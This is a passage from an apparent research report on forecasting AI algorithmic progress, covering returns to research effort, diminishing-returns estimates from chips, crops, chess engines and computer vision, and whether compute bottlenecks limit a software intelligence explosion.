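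The last two columns matter for forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, because a slowdown delays distant milestones much more than near ones. In the steep case with 1.5-fold effort growth, a tenfold gain arrives 1.5 years later than on the old trend, and a 100-fold gain arrives 4.7 years later. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found the same pattern using a version of the law in which experiment compute is the only research input. They applied it to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that projection, a time horizon of one month at 50 per cent success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For the same horizon at 80 per cent success, which models reach later, the delay is seven years.

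### How soon a slowdown shows

The steep and gentle cases have the same r and end up at the same pace, but they take different times to get there. The adjustment has a convenient property. When effort grows at a constant rate, the gap between the current doubling time and the long-run one closes exponentially, and it halves every

ln 2 / (λ · g_R)

years. After the drop to 1.5-fold effort growth, that is 1.7 years in the steep case and 3.4 years in the gentle one. After five years the steep case has a doubling time of 18.8 months, almost the full 20.5, while the gentle case is still at 15.8.

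For a given r, λ is r times β, so a higher β means the pace adjusts sooner to a change in effort. The long-run pace for any given growth of effort depends only on r. If effort is frozen, the pace never settles, and the doubling time lengthens by β · ln 2 years every year, which is 8.3 months a year in the steep case and 4.2 in the gentle one.

Forecasters sometimes skip the adjustment and apply the long-run formula at once. Whitfill and colleagues do so, arguing that the gap halves within months while compute grows so fast. That is about right for threefold growth (7.6 months if λ is 1). The shortcut becomes inaccurate when growth slows a lot, because the adjustment then slows too. In the example, it would give a 7.6-fold gain (1.5 to the fifth power), while the full solution gives 19-fold or 33-fold.

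Early data would do little to distinguish the cases. One year after effort growth drops, A has risen 2.4-fold in the steep case and 2.6-fold in the gentle one, compared with threefold on the old trend. Estimates of A are far too rough to reveal a difference of that size. Data from a period of steady growth would not help either, because they determine only the ratio g_A/g_R, which equals r, and every pair of λ and β with the right ratio fits them equally well. To estimate β separately, researchers need data from a period in which the growth rate of effort changed, or direct evidence on the extent to which larger teams duplicate work.

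The law also treats λ and β as constants, but they can change. Forethought expects r to fall eventually in any field as the field nears a physical limit. If r falls, even the steep case would be too optimistic for the later years. Over one to three years, this matters less than the path of effort, which the forecaster has to supply separately.

### Two meanings of "without diminishing returns"

Projecting AI progress "without diminishing returns" can mean extending the trend with a fixed doubling time, without modeling research effort. It can also mean setting β to zero, so that each doubling needs the same amount of research as the last. Jones calls growth models of the second type "fully endogenous".

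With β = 0 the law simplifies to g_A = θ · R^λ, and the doubling time is ln 2 / (θ · R^λ). If effort is constant, the doubling time is also constant and the two meanings coincide. The example lab would then make 243-fold progress in five years without increasing its effort. If effort grows, the doubling time shrinks and the two meanings no longer coincide. With λ = 1, effort growth of 1.5-fold a year raises the growth rate of A by half every year, and the five-year gain is about 57 million-fold. If effort kept tripling every year, A would rise about 7-fold in the first year and about 3,000-fold by the end of the second.

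These numbers are absurd, and the lab's own past growth rules them out. If β had been zero and λ one while effort tripled every year, A would have grown 1.25-fold in the year before last and 1.9-fold last year, but it tripled in each. A steady doubling time with fast-growing effort is therefore evidence against β = 0, unless the extra effort made no difference.

A fixed doubling time therefore falls between the two versions of the law, though critics of trend extrapolation sometimes treat it as the optimistic extreme. When effort has been growing, extending the trend means assuming that diminishing returns exist and that effort will keep growing fast enough to offset them. A forecaster who believes that β is zero should project acceleration instead.

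### Absolute progress per doubling

Each doubling of A adds twice as many units as the one before. Going from 1 to 2 adds one unit, from 2 to 4 adds two, and from 4 to 8 adds four. A lab may therefore add more units each year than the year before, even as its doubling times lengthen.

How much each doubling adds and how long it takes are separate matters. Forethought illustrates this with the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 40 years to grow from 3.2 to 6.4 billion. The later doubling added sixteen times as many people in a small fraction of the time. In the law with frozen effort, each doubling also adds twice as much as the last but takes 2^β times as long, so the average gain per year changes by a factor of

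2 / 2^β = 2^(1−β)

from one doubling to the next. If β is below one, yearly gains rise. If β is exactly one, they stay the same: in the steep case A rises by 1.1 units every year forever. If β is above one, they fall.

In the gentle case, the factor is 1.41. If the lab's effort stays constant, it adds 1.4 units of A in the first year, 2.0 in the second, and 3.8 in the fifth. Over those five years, its doubling time rises from 7.6 months to more than two years.

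Whether absolute gains in A matter depends on what A is used for. Suppose a company has a fixed training budget and could sell twice as much if the budget went twice as far. Absolute gains in A are worth money to that company, and in the gentle case its business improves by more every year. Now suppose a developer only wants to reproduce one existing model as cheaply as possible. The cost is proportional to 1/A, so the savings shrink each year even if A keeps tripling every year. A model that cost $100 million to train costs $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $3.7 million after three, so the yearly savings are $67 million, $22 million and $7 million.

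### Progress can slow on one scale and not on another

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises with the logarithm of effective compute (A × T), and most other measures of capability are not proportional to effective compute either. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the ECI rises about 6.5 points for each factor of e, or 4.5 points per doubling. They find that this slope stays roughly constant over many orders of magnitude of training compute. Going from 1 to 2 units of effective compute therefore raises the index about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so the lab's score rises only as fast as its effective compute doubles.

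To see how the time horizon depends on compute, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so A is roughly constant. The logarithm of the horizon rose about linearly with the logarithm of compute, with a slope of 0.454 over about four orders of magnitude, so doubling effective compute multiplies the horizon by 1.37. If T grows fivefold and A threefold a year, the horizon doubles every 6.8 months. This is close to METR's first estimate of seven months but much longer than its recent estimates. The evidence comes from only two families, and the line flattened somewhat for the largest models.

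These slopes convert the gentle case with frozen effort into three measures. The table holds training compute fixed to isolate the effect of research, and it starts from a hypothetical time horizon of 10 hours.

| Year | Gain in A (units) | Gain in time horizon (hours) | Gain in ECI (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
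| 5 | 3.8 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Progress speeds up in units of A, stays nearly level in hours, and slows by almost two thirds in index points. All three columns describe the same research by the same people. (The sizes are rough. The two slopes together imply about ten ECI points per doubling of the horizon, twice the rule of thumb for the 80 per cent horizon, so they cannot both be right for current models.)

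Growth in training compute can hide much of the slowdown. Fivefold annual growth in T adds 10.5 ECI points a year on its own. With A also tripling each year, the index would rise by 17.6 points a year. Five years into the freeze, it would still rise by 12.5 points a year, even though A would be growing only 1.4-fold a year by then. Someone who watched only the index might see a modest slowdown in AI progress and miss that algorithmic research had lost most of its pace.

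Real data show the same dependence on scale. In Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, the capability score of the best models rises in a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (0.45 to 0.67). This is on the paper's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The method uses no information about dates or compute, so the straight line is a finding and not something the researchers built in. They then matched the scores to METR's time horizons and found that

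time horizon = exp(3.69 · C − 4.58)

where C is the capability score. The formula explains 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by 7.6, wherever the model starts. The straight line in the score is therefore an exponential in hours.

Scores with a maximum are the most misleading. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues for diminishing returns using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. It reports that the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 points in 2025, while yearly spending on research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But no model can score above 100 per cent, and mistakes in the questions may make the real maximum lower. Even steady progress would therefore produce smaller gains near the top of the exam. The capability score, which corrects for this effect,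 shows no such decline.

The rise in spending is better evidence, because it suggests that each step now costs more, as it would with any positive β. The rise does not show that progress has slowed or soon will, since a lab whose effort grows fast enough keeps a constant doubling time at any β. More effort per doubling, longer doubling times and smaller yearly gains are three different claims. In the steep case with effort tripling every year, each doubling takes more effort, but doubling times don't lengthen and yearly gains don't shrink. With effort frozen, each doubling takes more effort and more time, while the yearly gain in A stays constant.

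## Estimate how steep the diminishing returns are

A forecaster needs the return to research (r) to turn a forecast of research effort (R) into a forecast of algorithmic efficiency (A), but nobody can observe r directly. Estimates range from about 0.14 for corn yields to about 5 for computer chips, with the whole US economy at about 0.3. For AI, reasonable choices of data give anything from 0.9 to 3.3, because outsiders don't know how fast A is growing or how much of the labs' expansion counts as research.

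### A shortcut from two growth rates

On a steady path, A grows at the rate r · g_R. Rearranging gives the shortcut

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

The forecaster can therefore estimate r from the growth rates of A and of effort over the same period, without knowing λ or β. Both growth rates have to be continuous, so if A triples every year while effort doubles, r is ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6.

The shortcut gives the wrong r when growth is not on a steady path. In the earlier example of a lab whose effort growth drops from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the true r is 1. An economist who studied only the first year after the drop would see A rise 2.4-fold in the steep case and 2.6-fold in the gentle one, and calculate an r of 2.1 or 2.3. Even five years of data would give 1.4 or 1.7. These estimates are too high because A is still growing quickly from the earlier expansion, but the shortcut compares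 that growth only with the slower effort growth that followed. When effort growth speeds up, the estimate of r is too low.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, show that the shortcut works well if effort keeps rising and λ is large. If λ is small, A responds slowly to effort, and past conditions still affect it years later. As an alternative, they fit the whole law of motion, with a random noise term, to the data. The law has three unknowns (λ, β and θ), so fitting it requires measurements of A on at least four dates, and many more if the data are noisy.

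### Chips, crops and the whole economy

Economists' longest records cover older industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured effort as research spending divided by the wages of college graduates, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. They divided each technology's growth rate by that number to get its research productivity.

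The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 per cent a year from 1971 to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over that time, or about 6.7 per cent a year. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving every ten years. Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so β is 6.8 / 35, or 0.2, and r is 5.

| Field | β, with λ = 1 | r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | 0.2 | 5 |
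| Sales of listed US companies, three decades | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| US economy, 1930–2015 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Wheat yields, 1969–2009 | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Soybean yields, 1969–2009 | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Corn yields, 1969–2009 | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

(The two figures for each crop use different measures of the relevant research. For cotton, one of the two measures even gave a negative β, meaning that improvements got easier to find.)

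Chips have the gentlest diminishing returns in the table, even though their research productivity fell faster than the whole economy's. It fell because the industry expanded its research so quickly and improved chips so much. So if AI labs now need many more researchers per doubling, a forecaster should ask how many doublings have already occurred before concluding that returns diminish steeply.

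The measure of effort is the weakest part of these estimates. A graduate's wage may be a poor guide to the cost of a researcher of constant ability, since far more people now go to college. *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2019) tests this by assuming the wage grows one percentage point a year faster. This lowers β to 2.5 for the US economy and leaves it at 0.2 for chips.

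A more serious problem is that the data hardly show any effect of research on US productivity. Erdil and colleagues fitted the law to the same figures for 1948 to 2014 and got an r of about 0.25, close to the original. But they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the measured research had no effect. Most economists believe it did have one, but they need other evidence to support that belief. *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) challenges the claim of falling research productivity itself, mainly with detailed evidence from US agriculture.

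### Chess engines and other software

Software research resembles AI research more closely, and the best record comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each new version improves its rating. More computing time also raises the rating, at a known rate, so Erdil and colleagues could convert rating gains into efficiency, with about 99 points corresponding to a doubling of A. This gave them 255 measurements of A between 2013 and 2024. They measured effort by counting the tests of proposed changes that Stockfish's testing platform completed each day.

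Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and effort by 23 per cent, so the shortcut gives an r of 2.4. Fitting the whole law gives a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The shortcut overestimates r by a factor of three because λ is small. With this λ and effort growth, the gap between the current pace and the long-run pace takes almost eight years to halve, so 11 years of data mostly reflect that adjustment.

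Unlike the US productivity data, the chess data show that effort matters (p = 0.004). But developers may run more tests when the program seems ready for a big improvement, which would make it hard to separate cause from effect. Much of the progress also came in one jump in 2020, when Stockfish started using a small neural network to judge positions. The number of tests is also closer to a measure of experiment compute than of the number of people.

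For four other fields, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a range for r of 0.03 to 37, then narrowed it for each field using that average and the growth in the number of people publishing in the field.

| Field | Growth of efficiency | Yearly growth of effort | r from the shortcut | r from the fuller method | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
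| Chess, 2013–2024 | 55 per cent a year | 23 per cent | 2.4 | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | doubles in 9 months | 89 per cent | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | doubles in 11 months | 58 per cent | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | doubles in 2 years | 9 per cent | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | doubles in 6.3 years | 8 per cent | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |

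(Outside chess, the growth of effort follows from the efficiency figures and the shortcut. The range for chess follows from its standard error.)

Logic solvers, which look for variable values that make a logical formula true, have the highest r and some of the weakest evidence. Their two-year doubling time comes from combining a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual doubling time for chips. For computer vision, the author count covers only papers that also concern deep learning, which grew from almost nothing. A broader count would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

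Epoch AI gives chess more weight than the other four fields because its data are much better. But computer vision is much closer to the training of today's models, so a forecaster should not treat the chess estimate of 0.83 as the answer for AI. The five fields together suggest that r is probably higher for software than for the US economy, but they do not settle whether it is above or below 1.

### From image recognition to AI systems

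Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson extended these estimates to AI as a whole in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They took the 1.4 for computer vision as their best evidence and added a rough figure for algorithms in general. The median algorithm for large problems had improved by 28 per cent a year, while the number of programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US had grown by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 4. They warned against relying on that number because graduates and programmers mostly do work other than improving algorithms.

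Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate by up to a factor of two for improvements after the first stage of training, and by perhaps another factor of two for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. Their best guess was an r of 1 to 4. If hardware stopped growing, they would lower it to 0.5 to 2, because researchers could no longer run more and larger experiments each year.

Davidson's follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), goes through the adjustments one at a time:

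| Adjustment | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, with effort measured by the number of researchers | 1.4 |
| Doubled, because more efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Multiplied by 1.45 for improvements after the first stage of training | 4 |
| Lowered because experiment compute would stop growing | 3 |
| Multiplied by 9/16 because researchers could no longer find methods that work only on larger hardware | 1.7 |
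| Lowered by 0.5 because returns should worsen as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The final estimate is close to the first only because large upward and downward adjustments happen to cancel. Most of these adjustments are judgements. The doubling, for example, is a compromise between the factor of 1.7 suggested by small machine learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. The factor of 9/16 has the firmest basis. It is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double, nine months by Epoch AI's method and 16 months when OpenAI measured progress at one fixed level of accuracy. Davidson's range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying the median by three.

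Davidson made the estimate for a world in which AI systems do all AI research and compute no longer grows. Before that point compute is still growing, so the reductions for fixed hardware do not yet apply. The 4 from the middle of the table is still too high, because it attributes all the progress to researchers and none to their growing compute. Counting compute as part of effort lowers r, because the same progress then took more effort.

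### The same letter for different quantities

Davidson's 1.2 is also an estimate of λα/β, not λ/β, where α is the weight of thinking, as opposed to experiment compute, in research effort. His median values of 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β give 1.2 for λα/β but 2.4 for λ/β. Using 1.2 as r in g_A = r · g_R, where R already includes compute, would halve the projected growth rate.

The estimates also define output differently. The computer vision figures measure the compute needed for training, while the reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice a system needs. The Stockfish figures measure the speed of a finished program. Forethought counts anything that makes AI systems more useful as researchers, including new abilities. Finding an r of 1.4 under one definition therefore does not confirm the same value under another.

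This matters most for the claim that progress accelerates itself when r exceeds 1. Epoch AI's version of that argument assumes that AI systems do all the research and that experiments are no constraint. It defines A as the amount of research those systems can do with a given amount of compute. Estimates of training efficiency do not directly test whether r exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities instead of r. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. They write the effect of past progress on new progress as 1−β.

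A forecaster comparing two estimates should check what counts as output and effort in each, and whether effort includes compute.

### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

Estimates of g_A for AI also disagree. Ho used more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard text collections and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. A therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with an interval of 1.8- to 5.3-fold. This historical estimate covers only the first stage of training and leaves out most of what developers have since added.

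Ho later described a serious weakness in his method for Epoch AI. It treated all labs as equally good at any given date, though some have much better algorithms and data than others. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could greatly distort the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Published estimates for the first stage range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

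Ho's best guess for all stages of training together is the tenfold yearly growth in efficiency mentioned earlier, but one comparison supports a lower number. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did far better on the MMLU exam, which implies that efficiency grew two- to fivefold a year. Tenfold growth would also mean a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later and does not look radically different in design.

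Better data could explain part of such a gain. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Larger training runs may explain another part, since some methods save more compute at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested changes in model design and training, but not better data, and its results imply growth of only 2.2-fold a year at 10²³ operations.

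Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, and the cost of running a model of given quality had halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought's Eth and Davidson chose an intermediate doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year. A little over four months later, Davidson's follow-up assumed a doubling every three months, or 16-fold growth a year, because it used a broader notion of software, so the estimate depends heavily on how A is defined.

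### Low, middle and high pairings

For effort, the estimates of two- to threefold yearly growth in lab staff and 3.3-fold growth in AI chips provide a rough range. Chips have to stand in for experiment compute. Three choices cover most of the plausible ground: staff that double each year, chips alone, and an even blend of staff growing 2.5-fold and chips growing 3.3-fold. The blend grows about 2.9-fold a year. The shortcut then gives these values of r:

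| Yearly growth of A | Effort grows 2-fold (staff) | Effort grows 2.9-fold (blend) | Effort grows 3.3-fold (chips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold | 1.5 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 4-fold | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The low pairing gives 0.87, the middle one 1.3 and the high one 3.3. Using the ends of Epoch AI's range for A (twofold and 50-fold) would widen the spread, from 0.6 to 5.6.

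The top row mixes two periods, because Ho's data end in 2023 and the staff and chip figures begin about then. If effort grew more slowly in the earlier decade, the row's r is too low. The number of people publishing on deep learning for computer vision grew 1.9-fold a year between 2012 and 2022. Pairing that with Ho's 2.8-fold a year gives an r of 1.6.

The middle value of 1.3 is a sensible starting point only because it avoids the extreme assumptions on both sides. It also depends on the labs being near a steady path. If λ in AI research is as small as in chess, the true r could be well above or below the value in the table, depending on whether effort growth has recently sped up or slowed.

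For one common task, the uncertainty about r matters less than the table suggests. Suppose a forecaster expects effort growth to slow to 1.5-fold a year. The long-run growth rate of A is r times the new growth rate of effort, and r itself came from dividing the old growth rate of A by the old growth rate of effort. So

new g_A = old g_A × (new g_R / old g_R).

If effort had been growing 3.3-fold, the growth rate of A falls to 34 per cent of its old value, and if effort had been doubling, it falls to 58 per cent. If A was growing fourfold a year before the slowdown, its doubling time lengthens from 6 months to about 18 months in the first case and 10 months in the second. Given A's old growth rate and the size of the drop in effort growth, the result does not depend on r.

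That reasoning works for a slowdown in the same kind of effort that produced the past data, but not when a new kind of effort arrives, such as AI systems that take over research tasks. The forecaster must then estimate how much effort these systems add and multiply the growth in effort by r, so the forecast again carries the full uncertainty about r.

### What the two growth rates miss

A is the progress left over after accounting for training compute, so it includes every error in the compute estimates and the effect of every input that nobody counted. For example, labs spend billions of dollars on training data. If better data raises A but R leaves out the people who produce it, the estimate of r is too high. Economists have the same problem when they estimate productivity. For China's economy, the choice of data alone can change estimated productivity growth from 3.6 per cent a year to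 about zero.

Headcount is a poor measure of effort as well. A forecaster could count only people who work on the leading models or everyone who publishes on machine learning, and the narrow group usually grows faster in a young field. Bloom and colleagues abandoned a study of the price of light because they could not decide which research to count. Work on generators, fluorescent bulbs, LEDs and much else had lowered the price. New hires may also be less productive than existing staff. Spending is flawed too, because labs that compete for the same researchers drive up salaries, so the extra money buys less research than it seems to.

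Estimating λ and β separately takes far more data than estimating their ratio, r, because steady growth determines only the ratio. For the US economy, the correlation between A and research effort is 0.974. By a rule of thumb in Erdil and colleagues, a correlation that high makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three for estimating λ and β separately. Published values for AI, including Davidson's λ of 0.6, are therefore mostly assumptions.

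Even a perfect estimate of past returns might not apply to the future. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in cancer rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell, so ideas can get easier to find for a while. Progress in AI algorithms has also come in bursts. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the move to the transformer accounts for 72 per cent of the measured gains up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale. Estimates of r will be higher for periods that include such a change than for periods that don't, even if the underlying difficulty of research is the same. A forecaster with only a few years of data should therefore not read much into a year-to-year change in r.

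### Ideas that only a better researcher could find

All these estimates assume that enough weaker researchers can replace a stronger one. That may be wrong, because a single exceptional researcher might have ideas that a thousand average ones could not, and the same could be true of AI systems. The historical data can't settle this, because they come from human researchers, whose abilities have changed much less than those of AI models.

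In Forethought, Davidson counts a capability gain as one doubling of software if it speeds up research as much as doubling the number of AI copies would. He estimates that when developers double training efficiency and use the saving to train a better model, the improvement is equivalent to about two doublings in the number of copies. This is why he makes the first upward adjustment, from 1.4 to 2.8.

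The conversion is useful when more copies of a weaker system could do the same work more slowly or at greater cost, but it fails for ideas that no number of those copies would find. Davidson calls the conversion speculative. His model leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI opens up new forms of progress, and he accepts that it therefore understates the likelihood of extreme outcomes. If AI systems began to find ideas that weaker copies could not, A would grow faster than staff, compute and the number of AI copies could explain, and the shortcut would give a rising r.

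## Add the limit set by computing power

Research effort (R) has so far been a single index, but its parts can grow at very different rates. A lab that puts thousands of AI agents to work on research gains a lot of labour but no chips to test the agents' ideas. Some better algorithms also save compute only in very large training runs, so a lab without enough compute for such runs gains little from them. A shortage of compute can therefore slow the search for new algorithms and make them less useful.

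### Replacing experiments with labour

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For research labour L and experiment compute E, it is

R = [γ · E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is the weight of compute, between zero and one. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent. At σ = 0 the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. At σ = 1 the function takes the simpler form R = E^γ · L^(1−γ), which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

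Suppose labour rises tenfold, compute stays fixed, and the two have equal weights. With both inputs starting at 1, σ = 0.5 gives

R = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8.

With σ = 1, effort rises by the square root of ten, or 3.2-fold. With σ = 2, it rises 4.3-fold.

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
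| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100-fold | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

With a parallel-effort exponent (λ) of 0.5, the 3.2-fold rise in effort makes discovery only 1.8 times as fast.

Whenever σ is below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a limit, which depends heavily on σ. In an example from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold if σ were about 0.83. At σ = 0.5, the limit is only twofold.

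For small increases in labour, σ hardly matters. Doubling labour raises effort by 33 to 46 per cent across the whole table. The weights matter more. If compute has a weight of two thirds instead of one half, a tenfold rise in labour at σ = 1 raises effort 2.2-fold instead of 3.2-fold.

Over longer periods, σ determines whether AI researchers could sustain an acceleration on a fixed stock of chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions for this, assuming AI can do all the research labour. If σ is above 1, a return to research (r) above 1 is enough. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the diminishing returns exponent (β) would have to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human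 researchers could then produce an intelligence explosion without AI.

The condition for σ = 1 is much harder to meet than it looks. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate the weight of compute from its share of research spending, which equals the weight if labs spend efficiently. They put it at about 0.67. For OpenAI, they combine threefold yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency (A) with 3.7-fold growth in compute and 2.3-fold growth in staff, which gives

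r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.95.

With compute fixed, only labour counts, and its weight is one third, so the relevant return is about 0.3. Ho and Whitfill also give higher estimates of r based on the number of published papers, but after the same adjustment all of their central estimates are below 1.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

If labs minimise their costs, their spending reveals σ. The cheapest mix of inputs satisfies

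ln(E/L) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant,

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute, so σ is the slope of a straight line. Whitfill and Wu fitted this line to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers in those years, and the labs bought so much more of it per researcher that σ came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. On that estimate, labour replaces compute easily.

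Whitfill and Wu then measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Frontier models keep growing, so an experiment at, say, a thousandth of frontier scale needs more compute every year. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, yet the labs spent a shrinking share of their money on wages. With this measure, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, additional researchers contribute nothing unless the lab also runs more experiments.

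The second result relies most on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio that The Information reported for OpenAI in 2024. The level of the ratio does not affect σ, but holding it constant means that the number of frontier experiments never changes. It also puts the same training compute series on both sides of the regression, which Whitfill and Wu warn could make the estimate badly wrong.

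The raw-compute version has better data but fails a different test. If it described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should leave σ unchanged, but σ drops from 2.58 to about zero. Most of Whitfill and Wu's robustness checks, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024, reproduce the original contrast. Calculating compute prices differently, however, lowers the raw-compute estimate to 0.89, just below 1. Whitfill and Wu leave the question open because they have only four companies, incomplete wage data and no certainty about which version is right. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, also call the findings inconclusive.

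Better algorithms alone might ease the shortage of compute. When A doubles, a lab can repeat last year's experiments with half the compute or run twice as many with the same amount. This helps if small experiments remain informative, but not if experiments have to keep pace with the largest training runs, which benefit from the same doubling and become more powerful just as fast.

### How labs divide their research compute

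OpenAI uses most of its research compute for work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Company | Period | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
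| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

The rest is only a rough measure of experiment compute, because it includes the cost of generating training data and of training models that the companies never released. The shares also measure spending, and experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computing operations than of spending. Without one video model, MiniMax's higher share would be about 12 per cent.

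OpenAI's figure comes from documents the company showed investors before the end of 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion for research and $5 billion in total.

The large share suggests that labs value experiments highly, and it supports giving compute a large weight in the CES function. It can't be used to estimate σ, because one year's split of spending is consistent with any value of σ.

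AI researchers also need chips to run on. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If a lab's total compute is fixed, every additional agent leaves less for experiments, so the tenfold rise in labour in the example would not leave E unchanged.

Ho and Whitfill want to replace arguments about historical data with experiments. A lab could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much progress they make. It could also check how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, compute is less of a constraint than it seems. But checking this at the frontier requires a training run of that size, which few organisations can afford.

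Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper versions, such as running the budget experiment with AI agents instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be more useful for estimating the weights than σ, since doubling labour gives similar results at any plausible σ. Asking about ten times the researchers would reveal more about σ, though managers would have less experience to base an answer on.

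### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute can also limit progress after researchers have found a better method. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the value of an algorithm depends on the size of the training run. They started with a small transformer and swapped its components for older alternatives one at a time, measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together made the transformer 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the main design for language models before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

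They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers). The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with size, but a transformer with older components trailed the modern one by about the same factor throughout. Newer components therefore help small and large developers about equally, while switching from the LSTM to the transformer helps large developers far more.

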